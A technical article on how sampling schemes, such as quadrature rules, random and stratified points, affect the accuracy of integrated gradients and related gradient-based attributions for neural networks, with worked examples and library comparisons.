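# How the choice of sample points affects gradient-based attributions for neural networks

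## What gradient-based attributions estimate and where sampling enters

Gradient-based attribution methods explain individual predictions of a neural network. For a photograph that the network classifies as a goldfinch, such a method gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to that result. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used one of these methods to find which parts of a retinal photograph drive a network's grade for diabetic eye disease, and which words a question classifier relies on, such as "charles", which the classifier associated with yes/no questions. Most of these methods compute the network's gradient at many altered copies of the input and average the results, so the scores depend on which copies are used.

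### The gradient and saturation

A network can be written as a function $F$ that takes $n$ input features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a single number. A classifier has one output per class, so $F$ is usually the score of the class being explained. The gradient of $F$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial F/\partial x_i$, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. An attribution is also a list of $n$ numbers, but its $i$-th entry measures how much feature $i$ contributed to the output rather than a rate of change.

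For a linear model $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, the gradient is the list of weights, and multiplying each weight by its feature splits the output into one part per feature. Early work carried this idea over to deep networks and treated the gradient at the input as a map of the important pixels. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) discuss two problems with this approach. The first is that the maps look noisy, possibly because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. When they changed an image too slightly for a human to see, the derivatives for a single pixel varied a lot, although the network still classified the image correctly. The second problem is saturation, which means that a feature can strongly affect the output overall and still have a derivative near zero at the input.

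Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient attribution is also zero, even though only this feature could have raised the output. Image classifiers show the same pattern. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually blended a starting image into a photograph and recorded the score for the correct class at each stage. The score rose early and then flattened, so its slope was small at the finished photograph.

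### Integrated gradients, the baseline and completeness

The fix that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed is to collect gradients all the way from a reference input to the actual one. The reference input $x'$ is the baseline, and it represents the absence of signal: a black image, for instance, or for text a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), has the formula

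$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-feature example with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

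IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions always add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, $F$ changes along the line from $x'$ to $x$ at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate gives the total change. Completeness also solves the saturation problem, at least in the clearest case, where the input and the baseline differ in only one feature. That feature must receive the whole difference in output.

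The derivatives must exist almost everywhere on the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the simple counterexample of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is not differentiable anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal but would get zero attribution if the baseline were all zeros.

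Completeness also does not single out one correct answer. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, another example from Sundararajan and colleagues. IG assigns the full increase of 1 to $x_1$. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all the orders, which gives each feature one half. Both attributions sum to 1, so both satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that IG was unique under some further axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that others have since found counterexamples, and they prove four repaired versions, each with its own set of axioms. The case for computing the IG integral is therefore good, but it depends on which axioms one accepts.

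### The common form

An average over $\alpha$ is an average over inputs on a line, and nothing forces anyone to stay on the line. Let $q$ be any probability distribution over inputs. Then a general gradient-based attribution is

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\,c_i \,\frac{\partial F(z)}{\partial z_i}\right],$$

where $c_i$ is either 1 or the feature's change from a baseline. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025), in *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, write nearly the same expression, with $c_i = 1$ and with the absolute value of each gradient, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel.

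Four well-known methods fit this form. IG draws points from the line. SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) draws noisy copies of the input. Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), draws a random baseline and then a random point between it and the input. Luo and colleagues draw masked copies of the input, in which each pixel is randomly kept or set to zero. The last column of the table gives each method's exact result for the function $f$ above at $x = 2$.

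| Method | How to draw $z$ from $q$ | Factor $c_i$ | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | always the input itself | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | a uniformly random point on the line from the baseline (0) to the input | change from baseline | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1) | 1 | 0.16 |
| Expected gradients | a random baseline (uniform between 0 and 2), then a uniformly random point between it and the input | change from the drawn baseline | 0.25 |
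| Random masks | the input with each feature kept with probability 0.3, otherwise set to 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The rows with a factor of 1 are average slopes and the others are amounts of output, so the numbers aren't all in the same units. Each number is the exact average under its own $q$.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reach a similar result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by asking which linear model best approximates the network over a neighbourhood of inputs. They choose the model whose gradient has the smallest expected squared distance from the network's gradient. A linear model's gradient is constant and equal to its weights, and the constant with the smallest expected squared distance from a varying quantity is that quantity's mean, so the best model's weights are the network's average gradient over the neighbourhood. This gives SmoothGrad when the neighbourhood is Gaussian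 noise around the input, and IG with a zero baseline when it is the input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1.

They also prove that no single explanation works well in every neighbourhood, unless the network itself belongs to the class of simple models used to approximate it. The common form shows why. If $F$ is linear, its gradient is the same at every $z$, so $q$ doesn't affect the average. The more the gradient varies with $z$, the more the average depends on $q$.

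### Target and sampling error

In practice, a computer evaluates the gradient at finitely many inputs and takes a weighted sum. A sampling scheme is the rule for choosing those inputs and weights. Its target is the value the sum would approach with unlimited samples, and the sampling error is the difference between the computed attribution and that target.

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the IG integral with $m$ evenly spaced points, at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, each with weight $1/m$. In the one-feature example, this gives 0.80 for $f$ with 5 points, 0.91 with 11 and 0.99 with 101. The exact value is 1 regardless of $m$, so the error falls from 0.20 to 0.01.

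Suppose a scheme places three quarters of its points, at random, in the half of the line nearer the input. The estimate from a plain average then approaches 0.5, because only a quarter of the points fall where the derivative is 1. Adding more points does not help, since 0.5 is the target of that scheme. Doubling the weight of each point in the sparse half and multiplying the other weights by two thirds makes the estimate approach 1 again. Moving the points therefore affects only the error if the weights are adjusted to match. Without that adjustment, it amounts to using a different $q$, which changes the target.

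Some methods deliberately change the quantity being estimated. Kamalov, Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, add a weight inside the IG integral to emphasise some parts of the line over others. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, show that completeness generally fails with such a weight. Random baselines also change the quantity being estimated. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that when a bank uses them to compare two runs of a forecasting model, the scores explain the gap between the second run and an average reference forecast, but the bank may have wanted to explain the gap between its two actual runs.

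A single setting can also change both the target and the error. In SmoothGrad, the number of noisy copies affects only the error, but the amount of noise is part of $q$ and so affects both. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal et al., 2021) found that SmoothGrad needs fewer samples to stabilize when the noise is smaller. This doesn't necessarily make the attribution more accurate, because the target changes too. In the example above, halving the noise moves the target from 0.16 to 0.02, most of the way back to the saturated gradient that averaging was supposed to improve on.

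A common complaint about attribution is that different methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to differences in the baseline, the path or the distribution of perturbed inputs. Extra computation can't remove that part of the disagreement, because the methods converge to different values.

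### Why sampling is necessary, and what it costs

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compute IG exactly, without sampling, for networks that use ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so they find every point where the line from baseline to input crosses from one linear piece to the next. The gradient is constant between crossings, so one evaluation per segment is enough. The number of segments can grow quickly with depth in the worst case, but in practice the search often took seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

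Other exact methods restrict the network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) removes the constant (bias) term from every layer of a suitable network, so that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. The gradient is then identical along the line from a zero baseline, and IG reduces to $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, which takes a single gradient evaluation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds networks for graph data out of polynomials only. With $L$ nonlinear blocks, $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points give the exact integral, so four points suffice for three blocks.

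Standard networks mostly lack such structure. Feng and colleagues note that their activations and normalisation layers leave no usable formula for the derivative along the line. Averages over noise are even harder to compute exactly because they cover every direction of the input space at once, and Smilkov and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable. Attribution methods therefore estimate these quantities from samples. Each sample requires a forward pass, which computes the output, and a backward pass, which goes back through the layers to compute all $n$ derivatives together.

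The number of samples this takes varies widely. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to bring the approximation within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which applies the same kind of integral to routes through an image network, reports sums within 1% of the output difference with as few as 8 steps. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a language model's uncertainty to its prompt, used 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of five more, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations, excluding trial runs.

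The computation time matters most to people who want attributions during training, for example to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues cite a thirtyfold increase in training time from using IG this way. Erion and colleagues use only one random draw per example at each training step, arguing that the errors average out over many steps. Hesse and colleagues are less convinced. Expected gradients satisfies all six of the axioms they consider once it has converged, but a single draw satisfies only the one requiring a score of zero for features the network ignores. In their experiments, training penalties based on a single draw were also less effective.

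## Evenly spaced, Gaussian and random points on a fixed path

For a given baseline and input, the IG integral has one exact value per feature. Every scheme in this section estimates that value, so the schemes differ only in sampling error, and the better scheme is the one that comes closer with the same number of gradient evaluations.

Write $g(\alpha)$ for the derivative of the output with respect to one feature at position $\alpha$ on the path, with the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the input at $\alpha = 1$. IG multiplies the feature's change by the integral of $g$. A quadrature rule replaces this integral with a weighted sum,

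$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_k w_k\, g(\alpha_k).$$

All features share the same points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$, although each has its own $g$.

### Five rules and their errors for a smooth gradient

The left, right and midpoint rules cut the path into $m$ equal intervals and evaluate the gradient once in each, at the start, end or middle. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, so this takes $m+1$ evaluations. The Gauss–Legendre rule (unrelated to Gaussian noise) uses unequal spacing and weights. Its points come from the roots $t_1, \dots, t_m$ of the Legendre polynomial $P_m$, which all lie between −1 and 1.

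| Rule | Points | Weights | Error for a smooth $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0, \tfrac1m, \dots, \tfrac{m-1}{m}$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | at most $\max\lvert g'\rvert/(2m)$ |
| Right | $\tfrac1m, \tfrac2m, \dots, 1$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | at most $\max\lvert g'\rvert/(2m)$ |
| Midpoint | $\tfrac{1}{2m}, \tfrac{3}{2m}, \dots, \tfrac{2m-1}{2m}$ | $\tfrac1m$ each | at most $\max\lvert g''\rvert/(24m^2)$ |
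| Trapezoid | $0, \tfrac1m, \dots, 1$ | $\tfrac1m$ each, but $\tfrac{1}{2m}$ at the two ends | at most $\max\lvert g''\rvert/(12m^2)$ |
| Gauss–Legendre | $(1+t_k)/2$ | $1/\big[(1-t_k^2)\,P_m'(t_k)^2\big]$ | zero if $g$ is a polynomial of degree $2m-1$ or less |

The left rule's error comes from the slope of $g$. Within an interval of width $1/m$, $g$ differs from its starting value by at most $\max|g'|$ times the distance from the start, so the error in the area is at most $\max|g'|/(2m^2)$. Summing over the $m$ intervals gives the bound in the table, $\max|g'|/(2m)$. The same argument applies to the right rule, measuring from the other end of each interval. With the midpoint rule, a constant slope causes no error because the overestimate on one side cancels the underestimate on the other, so only the curvature of $g$ contributes. The trapezoid rule also cancels the slope. Its error comes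 from the gap between the curve and the chord that joins its ends, and *Joint neural inference of dynamics and noise covariance for SDEs* (2026) derives the bound from that gap.

The left and right sums differ only in that the left includes $g(0)$ and the right includes $g(1)$, and the trapezoid sum lies halfway between them. The right rule therefore equals the trapezoid rule plus $(g(1)-g(0))/(2m)$. In a saturated network the derivative is often large near the baseline and close to zero near the input, which makes this term negative, so the right rule tends to underestimate the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this rule for IG. The midpoint rule needs the same number of gradients as the left rule, as *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes. That paper, which integrates gradients along learned curved paths, keeps the left rule because it is simpler.

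Gauss–Legendre can be exact for polynomials up to degree $2m-1$ because it has $m$ points and $m$ weights to adjust, as many numbers as such a polynomial has coefficients. For $g(\alpha) = \alpha^3$, whose integral is 0.25, and $m = 2$, the left rule gives 0.06, the right rule 0.56, the midpoint rule 0.22 and the trapezoid rule 0.31. Gauss–Legendre puts its two points at 0.211 and 0.789 and gives exactly 0.25. Few networks are polynomials, but *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions* (Liu, 2025) recalls the classical result that the error shrinks exponentially with $m$ for any function that is analytic on the interval, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.

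Experiments on smooth models agree with these rates. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) treats users of the social network Bluesky as input features and attributes to them a measure of how much attention a topic gets. The measure is the logarithm of one plus the product of three averages (followers, posts and replies). Its exact IG value has a formula, so the error of the midpoint rule is easy to check. For 10,000 users, the relative error was $4.0\times10^{-3}$ with 5 points, $1.0\times10^{-3}$ with 10, $1.1\times10^{-4}$ with 30 and $1.1\times10^{-6}$ with 300. Doubling the points from 5 to 10 cut the error by a factor of four, and multiplying them by 60 cut it by a factor of about 3,600, which is 60 squared. The paper uses 30 points for measures without such a formula, because the integration error with 30 points was already a few hundred times smaller than the variation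 caused by picking a different random sample of users.

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) made a similar comparison on a wine data set for Gaussian processes, a family of smooth regression models. The exact attributions were again available. The trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola instead of a chord, were both clearly more accurate than the right rule.

The strongest result for Gauss–Legendre comes from the polynomial networks of Feng and colleagues. Each block squares its input, which doubles the degree, so four blocks give a polynomial of degree 16 whose derivative has degree 15. Eight Gauss–Legendre points should therefore integrate that derivative exactly, and the error with eight points fell to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. On the same network, the errors of ordinary IG, the trapezoid rule and Simpson's rule declined only gradually.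 The polynomial design lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of the five data sets and raised it slightly on the fifth. The guarantee of exactness doesn't extend to networks with ReLU activations or to softmax probabilities.

### Why ReLU networks break these rates

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant along the path until a unit switches on or off, where it usually jumps. This makes $g$ a step function. If the output is a softmax probability, $g$ curves between the jumps instead of staying flat. The bounds in the table assume that $g$ has a first or second derivative everywhere, but it has neither at a jump.

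For a staircase, each of the evenly spaced rules is exact on intervals without a jump. All the error comes from intervals that contain one, because the sample points don't determine where in the interval the jump falls. A jump of height $J$ adds an error of up to $J/m$ with the left or right rule and up to $J/(2m)$ with the midpoint or trapezoid rule. Both bounds are of order $1/m$, so the midpoint and trapezoid rules still halve the maximum error but no longer converge at a faster rate.

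The saturating example from the previous section, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, illustrates this. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the derivative is 1 on the first third of the path and 0 on the rest, so the exact attribution is $3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$. With five steps, the right rule has points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Only the first lies in the steep third, so the attribution is $3 \times \tfrac15 = 0.6$. The midpoint rule has two points there, at 0.1 and 0.3, and gives 1.2.

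| Scheme | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Left | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Midpoint | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Trapezoid (6 and 51 points) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Independent random points | 1 ± 0.63 | 1 ± 0.20 |
| One random point per interval | 1 ± 0.28 | 1 ± 0.03 |

The two random schemes give a different answer each time, so the table lists their mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

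With ten times as many steps, the evenly spaced rules have a tenth of the error. For a smooth function, the midpoint and trapezoid errors would have fallen about a hundredfold. Gauss–Legendre improves least with more steps. It has the smallest error of the five rules at 5 steps, but at 50 steps its error is still more than half of what it was at 5 steps and equals that of the right rule to two decimal places.

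Part of the reason is the spacing of the Gauss–Legendre points. Near position $\alpha$, neighbouring points are about $\pi\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}/m$ apart, which is closer than an even grid only in the outer 11% of the path at each end. In the middle they are up to 57% further apart, and a jump at one third of the path falls in this sparse region. The rest is chance. With 50 steps, one point falls at 0.332, just before the jump, and the rule counts its full weight as steep even though the steep stretch ends almost immediately afterwards. The result is 0.99 with 49 steps and 1.01 with 51.

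Liu gives a theory of this kind of luck for functions that are continuous but have a corner or a cusp. The error includes a term that oscillates as the number of points changes, in a pattern set by the corner's position. For a corner, the error is of order $1/m^2$. The theorem doesn't cover jumps. A user who knows where the corner is can also use the formula to choose a favourable number of points. However, a user who knew the position of every jump in a ReLU network could use the exact method of Sotoudeh and Thakur instead of a quadrature rule.

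A smooth activation function restores the fast rates only once the steps are short compared with the width of the bend. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ in the example with $\log(1+e^{10z})/10$ rounds off the corner over a few tenths of a unit and leaves the exact attribution at 1 to five decimals. The midpoint rule gives 1.04 with five points and is accurate to within a millionth with fifty, compared with an error of 0.02 for the ReLU version. If the bend were a hundred times sharper, fifty points would be too far apart to resolve it, and the function would behave like a ReLU again.

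### Koksma's inequality

A real network has many jumps, of different heights and in both directions. Koksma's inequality handles all of them together. For equally weighted points,

$$\left|\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m g(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha\right| \;\le\; V(g)\, D^*(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m).$$

$V(g)$ is the total variation of $g$, the total amount by which it rises and falls along the path. For a staircase this is the sum of the heights of all the jumps, counted as positive. $D^*$ is the star discrepancy of the points,

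$$D^* = \sup_{0\le t\le 1}\left|\frac{\text{number of points in } [0,t)}{m} - t\right|,$$

which measures how far the share of points in a first stretch of the path can differ from the length of that stretch. Aistleitner and Dick (2014), in *Functions of bounded variation, signed measures, and a general Koksma-Hlawka inequality*, credit the one-dimensional result to Koksma in 1942.

The proof is short for a staircase. Suppose $g$ is 1 up to position $t$ and 0 afterwards. Its integral is $t$, and the rule returns the share of points before $t$, so the error is at most $D^*$. A staircase is a constant plus a sum of such functions, each multiplied by the height of one jump. The constant causes no error, so the total error is at most the sum of the heights times $D^*$. *On Koksma-Hlawka inequality* (2011) describes the inequality as a way to extend a bound for intervals to every function of bounded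 variation.

The left and right rules have $D^* = 1/m$, and the midpoint rule has $D^* = 1/(2m)$, the smallest value possible with $m$ points. The same proof works for unequal weights if one counts the share of weight before $t$ instead of the share of points. This gives $1/(2m)$ for the trapezoid rule and roughly $0.79/m$ for Gauss–Legendre. All five rules therefore have an error of order $1/m$ on a ReLU network, and the midpoint rule has the best guarantee for a given number of points. In the example above, $V(g) = 1$ and the feature changes by 3, so the error of the midpoint rule with five points is guaranteed to be at most 0.3, and the actual error was 0.2.

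For a deep network the guarantee can be too weak to use. If a derivative flips between +1 and −1 a hundred times along the path, its total variation is 200. With 100 midpoint points, the inequality then allows an error of 1 in the average, as large as the derivative itself. *An extension of Koksma's inequality* (2020) replaces the total variation with the largest change that $g$ can accumulate over $2m+2$ separate stretches. This is finite for any bounded function, but it doesn't help here, because if the gradient swings from one extreme to the other more often than there are points, the new bound is no tighter than one based on the extremes alone.

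Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) points out that some functions reach the bound, but that errors of that size never occur in applications. The error on an even grid reaches the bound only if every jump falls at an unfavourable place in its interval and the signs of the jumps make the errors add up. In a network with many unrelated jumps, upward and downward errors partly cancel. The inequality is therefore more useful for describing the rate, $1/m$, than for calculating how many steps a particular network needs.

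### Random points

The simplest random scheme draws $m$ positions independently and uniformly from the path and averages the gradients. The typical error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $g$ along the path. Jumps don't affect this rate, but it is slow. In the example, $\sigma = \sqrt{2/9} \approx 0.47$, so with five points the typical error in the attribution is 0.63. About 13% of the time, all five points miss the steep third and the feature gets a score of zero. Reducing the typical error to 0.02 would take 5,000 random points, whereas the midpoint rule reaches that error with 50.

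Kamalov and colleagues estimated a weighted version of IG on a smooth function of three variables, both by drawing random baselines from the path and with an evenly spaced sum. They give an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ for the random version and $1/m$ for the sum. In their test, the evenly spaced sum was more accurate by orders of magnitude for the same number of gradients.

Random points give an unbiased estimate, so its average over many runs is exactly the target. An even grid makes the same error every time, which hardly matters for a single photograph but does matter when attributions are averaged over a data set. If most of the photographs have steep gradients near the baseline and flat ones near the input, the right rule underestimates in most of them, and the average over a million photographs is still too low, whereas random errors would cancel. The training method of Erion and colleagues,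 which makes a single random draw per example, depends on this cancellation.

Stratified sampling is also unbiased, and it avoids most of the noise. It splits the path into $m$ equal intervals and draws one random point from each. In the example with five steps, the interval from 0 to 0.2 always contributes a derivative of 1, and the last three intervals always contribute 0. Only the contribution from the interval between 0.2 and 0.4, which contains the jump, is random. Its point lands in the steep part two thirds of the time, so the attribution is 1.2 with probability $\tfrac23$ and 0.6 with probability $\tfrac13$. The mean is exactly 1 and the standard deviation is 0.28, less than half that of five independent points. With 50 steps, the standard deviation is 0.03 instead of 0.20.

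Stratified sampling with equal intervals can't do worse than independent sampling with the same number of points, as *Foundations of Monte Carlo methods and stochastic simulations* (2022) shows, but how much better it does depends on $g$. *Integration of bounded monotone functions* (2022) shows that, for monotone functions with values between 0 and 1, dividing the interval into equal pieces with one point each gives the smallest worst-case variance of any division. That variance is $1/(4m^2)$, a standard deviation of $1/(2m)$. The variance is largest for a single jump in the middle of a piece, so a ReLU kink is close to the worst case. If $g$ is continuous with bounded slope, the typical error falls faster, as $m^{-3/2}$, and *Optimal confidence for Monte Carlo integration of smooth functions* (2018) proves that no method can improve on that rate for such functions.

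Stratified sampling has another advantage for a network with many jumps. Its errors in different intervals are independent, so they partly cancel for any network. With 100 jumps of height $J$ in separate intervals, the standard deviation of the total error is at most $10 \times J/(2m)$. The midpoint rule's worst-case error is $100 \times J/(2m)$, although a network is unlikely to reach it.

This gain depends on sampling along a line. According to *Expected uniform integration approximation under general equal measure partition* (2021), $m$ independent points in $d$ dimensions give a mean squared error of order $1/m$, and stratification improves this to order $m^{-1-1/d}$. On a path, $d = 1$, so the improvement is a factor of $m$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so stratifying noisy copies of a whole image barely changes the exponent.

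### Software defaults and step counts

Many users rely on their software's default rule. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, offers all five rules and defaults to Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps, according to its reference page, *Integrated Gradients*. The library's tutorial, also titled *Integrated Gradients*, explains that Gauss–Legendre is the default because it "approximates the fastest". This is true for smooth gradients, but in the ReLU example, Gauss–Legendre's error at 50 steps was twice that of the midpoint rule.

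The tutorial's examples show that accuracy depends heavily on where the kink lies. In one example, a small ReLU network has its only kink exactly halfway along the path, and the attributions, 1.5000 and −0.5000, are both correct to four decimals. Any symmetric rule with an even number of points would do equally well, since it puts half of its weight on each side of the middle. In another example, the kink is one third of the way along the path. Even with 100 steps, Captum returns 3.3428 for a feature whose exact attribution is 3.3333. This 0.3% error is harmless here, but it comes from a single kink.

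The trapezoid option has a separate problem in two libraries that took over Captum's integration code. In both tdhook and Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, choosing $m$ trapezoid steps produces $m$ points and therefore $m-1$ intervals, but the code weights the points as if there were $m$ intervals. The weights then add up to $1 - 1/m$ instead of 1. With 50 steps, every attribution for a linear model is 2% too low, although the trapezoid rule is exact for a constant gradient. The error is of order $1/m$ even for smooth networks, which removes the main reason to prefer the trapezoid rule over the left or right rule.

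Sundararajan and colleagues gave a range of 20 to 300 steps and advised users to check that completeness roughly holds, adding steps if it doesn't. They said the translation network needed more steps because it was highly nonlinear.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) ran this kind of test on language models, with nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap between the sum and the output difference changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less steadily, possibly because its architecture differs, and the study used 1,000 steps for it. Captum's default is 50 steps, so anyone who applies it to a language model without running the test risks a poor approximation. Large step counts also require a lot of computation, which is why some researchers look for better places to put the points.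 *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) argues that the usual step counts make IG impractical for many real uses.

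## How the error of an attribution estimate is measured

The examples so far were simple enough to work out the exact attribution by hand. For a real network the exact value is usually unknown, so users rely on indirect checks to judge whether they have taken enough steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine, their exact method for piecewise linear networks, to test how well these checks work.

### How ExactLine works

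ExactLine goes through the network one layer at a time and records a breakpoint wherever the network changes from one linear piece to another along the path. A layer that only multiplies by weights and adds constants maps a straight segment to a straight segment, so it adds no breakpoints. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes linearly along the segment, say from $q$ to $r$. If $q$ and $r$ have opposite signs, the unit switches on or off at the fraction $-q/(r-q)$ of the way, and ExactLine adds a breakpoint there.

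The ReLU layer bends the path at breakpoints but leaves it straight between them. ExactLine therefore treats each piece as a new segment and finds where the next layer's units switch. Linear maps preserve proportions along a segment, so a switch halfway along a transformed piece is also halfway along the original piece. In max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small window, a breakpoint occurs wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

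Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,\text{age} + 1.0\,\text{income} + 3), \qquad \text{premium} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.0\,\text{age} - 1.3\,\text{income} + 3).$$

The path runs from a 20-year-old earning \$30,000 to a 30-year-old earning \$50,000. The value inside the score's ReLU rises from −1 to 2, so that unit switches on after one third of the path. The value inside the premium's ReLU falls from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off after two thirds. Suppose another layer computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{score} - \text{premium})$. On the middle piece, between the two switches, the difference rises from −2 to 1. It crosses zero two thirds of the way along that piece, or five ninths of the way along the whole path.

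ExactLine then takes the gradient at the midpoint of each piece, multiplies each component by the corresponding feature's change over that piece, and adds up the results for each feature. For the approval score, the gradient is zero on the first third of the path and $(-1.7, 1.0)$ on the rest. Age changes by 10 over the whole path and income by 20, so the attribution of age is $-1.7 \times 10 \times \tfrac23 = -11.3$ and that of income is $1.0 \times 20 \times \tfrac23 = 13.3$. They sum to 2, which is how much the score rises.

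### True errors on three image networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image they computed the exact IG from a black baseline and the usual approximation with the left rule. The approximation used the number of samples that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended, which is enough for the attributions to add up approximately to the output difference. Its mean relative error was 25% on the small network, 24% on the medium one and 45% on the large one.

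They then measured how many samples each rule needed to come within 5% of the exact attributions. Some counts did well by luck, so five samples could be very accurate while four or six were poor. To limit this, they required the error to stay within 5% when they took up to five more samples. The table gives the average number of samples needed, with the number of gradients for the exact calculation in the second column.

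| Network | Exact | Left | Right | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they understate how many samples the hardest cases need. Still, reaching an error of 5% took far fewer gradients than the network had linear pieces. The trapezoid rule needed 33%, 39% and 17% fewer samples than the left rule. These savings fit the theory for ReLU networks, in which the trapezoid rule halves the maximum error but doesn't converge at a faster rate. On every network, the trapezoid rule was less accurate than the left and right rules for some images.

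Sotoudeh and Thakur recommended the trapezoid rule anyway, and advised users to choose the number of samples by running ExactLine on a test set before deployment. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), which describes ExactLine's successor, reports that the official IG code switched to the trapezoid rule as a result.

### Where exact computation stops

ExactLine only works if the network is piecewise linear. Batch normalisation is compatible with this, because after training it rescales activations by fixed numbers. Layer and group normalisation divide by the spread of the current activations, and attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. With these layers, the gradient keeps changing between ReLU switches, so one gradient per piece isn't enough. ExactLine therefore doesn't work for transformers, which include most language models. A softmax at the output causes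 the same problem, so even for a ReLU network the result is exact only for the class score before the softmax, not for the probability.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* gives this as the reason ExactLine can't handle the image classifiers InceptionV3, ResNet and ViT. The argument is right for ViT, which is a transformer, but the standard versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet use batch normalisation. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur classed nearly all the leading image classifiers that come with PyTorch as piecewise linear.

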